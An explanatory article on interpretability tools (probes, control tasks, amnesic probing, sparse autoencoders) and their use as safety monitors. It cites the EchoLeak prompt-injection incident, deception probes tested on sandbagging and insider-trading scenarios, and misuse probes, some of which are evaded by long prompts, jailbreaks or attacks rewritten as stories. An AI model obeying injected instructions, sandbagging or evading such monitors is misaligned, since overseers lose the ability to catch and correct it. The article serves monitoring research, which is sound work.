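Finding a fact in a model's internal representations doesn't show that the model used it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) applied the logit and Jacobian lenses to AI agents that gave in to a majority, and found that the agents still represented their original premise.

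This distinction matters for incidents like EchoLeak, where investigators could not tell whether Microsoft's assistant had missed the attack in a malicious email or recognised it and complied anyway. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens can show Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagging suspicious search results as a prompt injection, the same kind of attack. A similar reading at the email's tokens would suggest that the assistant had recognised the attack. Finding no such reading would be weaker evidence that the assistant had missed it, because the lens captures only part of what the activations contain.

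## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

A probe can detect a fact perfectly in a model that ignores it. Suppose the small loan network has a third internal unit, u₃ = c, which copies the postcode, and the last layer gives that unit a weight of zero:

refusal score = u₁ − u₂ + 0 × u₃

A probe on the three units detects the postcode with 100 percent accuracy, although u₃ never affects the score. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the best probe for a missed payment is right only 75 percent of the time. Ranking the fields by probe accuracy would therefore put the unused postcode above the two fields that decide the outcome.

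### Control tasks

A probe is a learned model, so its accuracy may come from what it learned from the labels rather than from how the network represents the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, they gave it a second task with meaningless labels. The real task was to predict the part of speech of each word in a text, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred. No rule of grammar connects words to these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. They then defined

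selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The linear probe's accuracy is therefore better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech, since the larger probe could have gained its extra 0.1 points by memorising words. Shrinking the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

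In the loan network, even a linear probe can easily fit meaningless labels. A linear probe on u₁ and u₂ identifies the applicants with exactly one problem with 100 percent accuracy. In the control task, each of the four combinations of a and b gets a random yes/no label instead. The activations take only three distinct values, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and a linear probe can fit any labels for three points that don't lie on one line. The probe therefore makes a mistake only when the two kinds of applicant at (1, 0) get different labels. This happens half the time and lowers its accuracy to 75 percent, so its average control accuracy is 87.5 percent and its selectivity is only 12.5 points.

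Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe memorise.

This explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks. A control label depends only on the word, and activations contain information about the word, so high control accuracy isn't due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.5 percent on a control task, only 19.8 points less than on the real one, so it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.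 *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe for the task would simply memorise each word's tag.

Control tasks are more convincing when they target a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether activations from one point in a model's written reasoning would work when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B,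 so they had detected more than position.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine a sender who has the activations x and the labels y, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already have the same probe p, this takes

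−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, which is the probe's total cross-entropy loss. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the full cost must include it. One option is to send the probe's weights, which takes more bits for a complicated probe.

The other option, the online code, avoids sending the weights. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

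L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose 100 loan files each have a yes/no label for a missed payment. The first ten labels cost one bit each. If the probe trained on them gives every remaining label a probability of 0.9, each of those costs 0.15 bits, and the total is about 24 bits. If the labels were random, ten of them would reveal nothing about the other 90, and the total would stay at about 100.

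Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. The table gives the results for the code that sends the weights.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

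At layer 1, the accuracies differed by less than 6 points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to describe. At layer 0, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity was negative. The real tags still had the shorter description. The description-length results also varied little across ten probe designs, whereas selectivity depends heavily on the design.

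The postcode in the loan network would score very well on this measure, because a single unit encodes it. A short description shows that information is easy to extract from the activations, but not that later layers extract it.

### Information the model does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether models represent properties that are useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They built a training set in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the model answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large set with mixed tenses.

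A probe for tense was 82.8 percent accurate on one of the networks trained only on the past tense, and 82.9 percent accurate on its counterpart trained on mixed tenses. Guessing would be 50 percent accurate. Probes for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results. High accuracy therefore didn't depend on whether the property was useful for the network's task.

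Much of this information came from the lists of numbers that represented each word at the start of training, which other researchers had produced earlier by training on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random lists instead, the accuracy of the tense probe on a network trained on the full dataset fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. In artificial data, probes detected properties with accuracy well above chance even when those properties varied randomly with respect to the task.

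These were small networks from before transformers became standard for this work, but the problem is probably worse for today's language models. They are trained to predict the next token in all kinds of text, which rewards tracking almost anything, so they will encode many facts that have no bearing on a particular decision.

### Removing the information

If a model uses a property, removing that property from its activations should change the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test:

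1. Train a linear probe for the property. For a yes/no property, this gives a direction w, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation: h′ = h − (w · h)w. Now w · h′ = 0, so this probe can no longer detect anything.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
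4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure how its output changes.

Any damage to the activations might harm the output, so the experiment also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. The test was applied to the last layer of BERT. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with 94 percent accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
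|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT's last step seems to rely on that information. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removal.

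The result for grammatical relations is much less clear. BERT has 768 numbers per token at each layer, and the procedure removed 738 directions, leaving almost nothing. Removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the last step. This restored word accuracy to about 93 percent or more for the other five properties but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information as well.

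A property that isn't used at one layer may still matter at an earlier one, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrase boundaries. The result also depends on whether the words are hidden. BERT is trained to predict hidden words, but in the test above the words were visible. When they were hidden, removing information about where phrases start or end lowered word accuracy by 0.8 or 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did.

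Removal can also be incomplete, because the procedure removes only information that a linear probe can detect. Suppose an analyst wants to remove "exactly one problem" from a layer that holds the loan fields a and b. If all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression gives both fields a weight of zero, so the procedure removes nothing. The next layer can still compute the property as u₁ − 2u₂, so an unchanged output would be no evidence that the model doesn't use it.

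The opposite error occurs when two properties are correlated. Suppose a layer holds a, b and c, and the postcode always matches the missed payment. A probe for the postcode with the usual penalty on large weights gives a and c equal weight. If we subtract the average activations and then remove the probe's direction, a and c both become zero, so the missed payment disappears along with the postcode. Some refusals then change, and the test wrongly suggests that the lender uses the postcode. Activation patching, which replaces the activations with those from another input, allows more specific tests.

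### Detecting an error without predicting the answer

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a similar separation in current language models. They gave four small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps, and inserted a wrong result for an earlier step into the conversation. They also ran one of the models with extended reasoning. A linear probe distinguished the corrupted conversations from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.985. It still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error missing from its training data.

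The same probe's scores did not predict which corrupted problems the model would fail after solving the clean version. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Without extended reasoning, the models never expressed doubt in their replies. Goel and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and saying, but they claim only that the error can be decoded, not that the models use or ignore that particular signal.

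Despite this result, the activations may still contain information about future mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect corruption and tested whether its score also predicted failure. If every corrupted conversation gets a high score, the score is little help in predicting which ones will end in failure. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes directly on whether a model would succeed, and those probes predicted success much better than chance. The failure figures probably also rest on few cases, because without extended reasoning the models solved only 23 to 31 percent of the clean problems, and the planted errors lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points.

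Still, the practical warning is sound. In an incident like EchoLeak, a probe might detect the hidden instructions in an email without showing whether the assistant would obey them.

### Correlates and new data

A probe can also fail to detect a property if it has learned to recognise something that merely accompanied that property in its training data. This may be why some truth probes fail on negated statements, as Bajwa and Poesio note. Such a probe might be detecting familiar word combinations instead of truth. "Paris is in France" is true, and its words often occur together. Adding "not" makes the sentence false, but "Paris" and "France" are still just as closely associated.

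*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) shows that a probe can fail even when the information it needs is present. Yoo and Skapars trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes trained on each of these datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95 using only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most.

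The role-playing probe had therefore relied on directions that generalised poorly. When Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples from the new datasets to choose 8 to 15 of the 100 directions, a probe still trained only on role-playing reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.832 on sandbagging. Without such labels, a language model that read descriptions of the directions and picked those likely to generalise raised the scores only to 0.881 and 0.662.

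The same failure occurs with skills that are harder to define. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to rate how well language learners write, using nine collections of essays in seven languages. Agreement with the official levels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.587 on new essays from the same collections but 0.379 on a collection left out of training. A simple model that used only the lengths of essays, sentences and words scored 0.446 and 0.336, so the probes beat it by only 0.043 on unfamiliar collections.

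The collections made shortcuts easy to learn. For example, 775 of the 806 Italian essays were at one of two neighbouring levels, so a probe could predict their level fairly well by detecting only that they were in Italian.

Probes for harmful requests can similarly learn to respond to alarming language. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained them on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmless and harmful requests. One harmless example is "How can I kill a Python process?" On this set, the probes for four models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier.

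At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of the harmful OR-Bench prompts and at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29 to 42 percent of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Some of these may be mislabelled, since the benchmark's labels come from its own moderation process. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem, as one that caught 90 percent of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of the harmful ones in OR-Bench.

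### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

A probe can fail just because prompts are longer than those it was trained on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe trained on short prompts, which averaged its score over all tokens, missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of attacks hidden in very long prompts.

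Averaging scores across tokens can make a probe miss an attack in a long prompt. Suppose an attack request takes 100 tokens that score 5 each, while ordinary code scores −1 per token. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, which is above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request leaves the average at about −1. Attention probes can weight some tokens more heavily, but their weights must sum to 1, so a huge number of irrelevant tokens can still dilute the signal.

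One remedy is to use only the highest-scoring tokens, but long prompts contain many chances for an innocent token to score high. The design that DeepMind selected looks at ten tokens at a time and takes the highest weighted average:

score = maxₜ (Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ), with j running over the ten tokens that end at t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ its attention weight. The probe has several such attention heads.

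| Probe, trained on short prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The new design also missed 2 percent of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), while the averaged linear probe missed 70 percent. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as part of a story, the new probe missed 42 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests, missed 21 percent.

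### Reuse, rare examples and live monitoring

A probe can be useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, as long as the probe's scores keep predicting the property on the inputs the model receives. Probes have done well by this standard in several demanding tests.

Tsatsos applied each of his four probes, without retraining, to two successors of the model it came from, a chat version and a version trained on the reasoning of a stronger model. On XSTest, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. This is surprising because the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe's score depends only on movement along its own direction w, so changes at right angles to w have no effect. If the angle alone mattered, a turn of 30 degrees would leave cos 30° = 87 percent of the separation between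 safe and unsafe prompts. The transferred probes kept 88 to 98 percent on the reasoning versions. However, they also flagged 38 to 68 percent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful on those versions, so anyone who reuses a probe should reset its threshold.

Probes can also work with very few examples of the behaviour they should detect. Tyagi and Heimersheim added hundreds of honest answers to a few dishonest ones, which raised the AUROC of their best probes by about 0.055 on average. The gain almost vanished once they had 50 or more dishonest answers. In a separate test on spam, adding one example written by a language model for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding ten or twenty for each real one made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the style of the artificial examples. Larger models generally needed fewer examples, although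 spam is a much simpler concept than a novel form of misbehaviour.

Companies are also building probes into the systems that run their models. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam that updates its score at every token. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from the records of AI agents. With a threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of benign records, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for the language model Kimi K3 reading the text. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6 percent. The comparison with Kimi K3 somewhat favours the probe, because the same procedure labelled both its training data and the test data.

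Google DeepMind's findings informed the misuse probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. The company's researchers also tested having the probe handle clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. Passing about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

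## Sparse autoencoders and how far to trust them

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into a large set of latents, only a few of which are active at a time. It is trained without labels, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they would with a probe. After training, the analyst tries to work out what each latent stands for.

### More concepts than dimensions

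A language model's activations are hard to interpret one number at a time. In many layers, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron. Some neurons in image networks respond to a single thing, such as a curve, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Most neurons there are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

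Under the superposition hypothesis, this happens because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore represent each concept with its own direction if the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes little interference when few concepts are present at once.

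Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial concepts into two numbers and recover them with a ReLU. When the concepts were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

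Suppose a model represents the three facts on the loan form with only two numbers. It gives the missed payment the direction (1, 0), low income (−0.5, 0.87) and the postcode (−0.5, −0.87), and adds up the directions of the facts that are present. The first number then responds to all three facts, so it is polysemantic. To read a fact back, multiply the activations by its direction and replace negative results with zero:

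| Facts in the file | Activations | Readings for payment, income, postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Low income | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Missed payment and low income | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are perfect for a file with one fact, largely because the ReLU removes the small negative readings that the overlap causes. With two facts the readings are too low, and with all three, as for our refused applicant, the activations are the same as for an empty file. Without a nonlinear step like the ReLU, a layer needs many more dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of concepts present at once.

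### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the loan example we knew the three directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, set out to find such directions from the activations alone. Their autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer. An encoder turns the activations h into latents z, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

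z = ReLU(Mh + v), ĥ = Mᵀz

Each row of M is a direction of length 1 that belongs to one latent. The encoder uses it to detect the latent, and the decoder adds it back in proportion to the latent's value. Training adjusts M and v to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most latents to zero, and the number α sets its strength.

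For the loan model, an autoencoder that had found the three directions would produce the readings in the table above if v were zero. With α = 0.1, a file with only a missed payment would then have no reconstruction error and a penalty of 0.1 × 1, so its loss would be 0.1. Setting v to −0.05 lowers the latent to 0.95 and the penalty to 0.095 but raises the error to 0.05² = 0.0025, so the loss falls slightly, to 0.0975. The penalty therefore makes the latents' values too low, even when their directions are right.

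Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 activations per token at each layer. Each autoencoder learned from between 5 and 50 million sets of activations, and training each one took less than an hour on one processor.

### From latents to labels

A trained latent has no name. Cunningham and colleagues labelled theirs with a procedure developed at OpenAI:

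1. Run the model on 50,000 short pieces of text and record the latent's value at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the pieces that activate the latent most, and ask for a description of what they share.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the latent's values on five other strongly activating pieces and five random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual values. This is the latent's interpretability score.

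The first five latents in one layer show how uneven the results were:

| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

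The fourth latent got the best score, although its description covers several unrelated things. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues scored single activations, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than all of these. Their advantage over independent component analysis disappeared by layer 4 of Pythia-70M, and in the last layer they had little advantage over any of the alternatives. Scores were much lower when the test used only random text, but the latents still scored highest.

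A label of this kind describes what activates a latent, not what the latent does to the output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) inferred the effect on the output from the model's weights. They applied the logit lens to each latent's decoder direction, which shows the tokens the latent should promote. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took latents whose promoted tokens formed a coherent group, set each to zero, and measured the change in the score of its top token. This change was larger than for a comparison latent of matched size in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer. Only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models met their criterion for promoting a coherent group of tokens, and the cutoffs they used are somewhat arbitrary.

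### Which latents the model uses

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents affect behaviour. They chose a task in which a model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The right answer is "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved its latents. Then they ran the original sentence and changed the activations at every token to

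h′ = h + Σ (zⱼ on the second sentence − zⱼ) × directionⱼ

where the sum covers a chosen set of latents. If these latents carry the name, the model's predictions should become those it makes for Vanessa. An automatic search ranked the latents by how much each one helped.

Replacing a few latents brought the model's predictions as close to the target as replacing a larger number of principal components did, and changed the activations less. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. This is direct evidence, which labels cannot provide, that the model uses what the latents represent. But the comparison did not include partly random autoencoders, which later did surprisingly well on a similar test.

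Case studies gave similar evidence. One latent activated almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the score of the token "s". We would expect this if the model uses the latent to complete words such as "let's".

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, and the missing part may affect the model's output. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 25 corresponds to a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. The model predicts noticeably worse from the reconstruction, so a list of active latents can omit something that drove a decision.

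A weaker penalty reduces the error but activates more latents. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off with no obvious best setting, which they take as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the activations.

Later autoencoders are far larger. Researchers have trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and Google DeepMind has published autoencoders with up to a million latents per layer for its Gemma 2 models. In a well-known demonstration, Anthropic increased one latent's activation until its chatbot brought the Golden Gate Bridge into every answer. Newer designs mostly change how latents become sparse. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero, so they don't need a penalty that shrinks the values. BatchTopK does the same across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

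These designs improve reconstruction, but the latents can become less dependable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK autoencoders in three sizes on GPT-2, with three values of k. For latents active between 0.5 and 5 percent of the time, this rate fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128, while the reconstruction error also fell. The number of latents in the autoencoder made almost no difference.

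This happens because, with a larger k, the latents just above the cutoff are barely ahead of those just below it, so a small change in wording can swap them. Latents closest to the cutoff disappeared after 94 percent of paraphrases, and those farthest from it after 0.6 percent. A training objective that keeps the original order at the cutoff raised the survival rate of rare latents by 9 percentage points. Not every disappearance is a fault, because some latents are supposed to respond to exact wording.

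### Splitting and absorption

Besides the apostrophe latent, two others responded to apostrophes, one in words such as "we'll" and the other in "don't". This is called splitting, where several latents share what a person would regard as one concept. An analyst who checks only one of them will think the concept is absent when another is active.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose every applicant with an eviction on file has also missed a payment, and the model represents a missed payment by the direction (1, 0) and an eviction by (0, 1). A file with both has the activations (1, 1). An autoencoder could represent these activations with two latents, each with a value of 1, at a penalty of 2α. A single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a value of 1.41 would rebuild them equally well at a penalty of 1.41α.

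The sparsity penalty therefore favours the second solution. The eviction latent absorbs the missed payment, and the missed-payment latent does not activate on the files of evicted applicants, where the payment problem is worst. Its label will still look right and its score will be high, because it works perfectly on ordinary files. An auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model had not detected an evicted applicant's missed payment.

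### Different latents from different seeds

If latents were the model's own units, two training runs on the same activations should produce the same latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares runs that differ only in the random seed that sets the initial weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents appeared in both runs. Autoencoders with the original sparsity penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of latents is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

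In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents reappearing across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable latents have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording.

Unstable latents can still reflect real structure. Some concepts may occupy a plane or a larger space instead of a single direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that researchers have found concepts with a more complicated geometry than one line. An autoencoder can cover a plane with many different pairs of directions, just as a map grid can have any orientation. Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that different seeds can recover the same space but divide it differently. An analyst who compares latents one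 by one would then see disagreement even though both runs found the same structure.

If an auditor explains a decision by citing a latent that doesn't reappear when the autoencoder is trained with a different seed, another auditor with the same model and data may be unable to confirm the explanation. Training several autoencoders with different seeds and reporting only the latents they share would be a sensible precaution.

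### Comparison with simple probes

If latents match the concepts a model uses, they should make it easier to train good probes, especially from few or poor examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

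The comparison imitated how a practitioner would choose a method. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its result on test data, first with only the ordinary methods available and then with the latent-based probes added. With plenty of clean data, they picked a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them did not help with scarce or unbalanced data either. In direct comparisons, the latent-based probes also did worse than logistic regression on the activations when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test data differed from the training data.

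For example, a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected that phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. It represented an English expression, although its label suggested a concept.

Earlier work at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar when they took each latent's maximum over all tokens, which raised the share of cases where latents beat ordinary last-token probes from 2 to 20 percent. When they let the ordinary probes use all tokens too, through attention, the share fell to 9 percent, so most of the apparent advantage came from comparing latents with probes that used only the last token.

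These results are stronger evidence against using latents as detectors than against using them as descriptions. Latents are computed from the activations, so they cannot contain information that the activations lack, and the reconstruction error shows that some information is lost. A probe on the raw activations has access to all the information in them.

### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual tests would reveal that an autoencoder had learned very little. They first built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained 71 percent of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only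 7 to 9 percent of the directions, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the directions that make them up.

For real activations nobody knows the right directions, so Korznikov and colleagues built three handicapped versions to compare with full training:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to activate them.
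- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or more.
- Frozen encoder: the pattern that activates each latent stays random apart from a learned threshold, and the decoder learns the directions.

All versions have 73,728 latents each and were trained on 500 million tokens of text run through Gemma-2-2B. Four tests compare them. Reconstruction is the share of variation explained. For interpretability, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it, with random guessing scoring 0.5. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best latent detects a given concept. Causal editing tests whether replacing latents can change one fact but not others, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

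According to the study's summary, the partly random versions match full training, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, these scores do not all come from the same version. The table gives the results for BatchTopK on three of the tests:

| Version | Reconstruction | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
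| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability and editing scores in the summary come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. No single version matched full training on every measure. Across several layers and two models, with three training runs each, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

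The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues prove that the soft-frozen latents are extremely unlikely to reach any given direction exactly, but the latents could still move a long way towards it. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68, but that limit still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a perpendicular direction.

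The editing scores also need care because they average whether the target fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would fail the first check and pass the second, scoring about 0.5, and the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly higher. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen version that reconstructed nothing scored 0.485 and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.53, so the test barely distinguishes them on that model.

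The interpretability result is the most damaging. In both decoder versions, the encoder could learn when each latent should activate, so it is not surprising that people can describe the texts that activate the latents. But the soft-frozen directions stayed close to random, so a clear label is weak evidence that the model uses a latent's direction. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues also suggest that the size of the dictionary inflates probing scores, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

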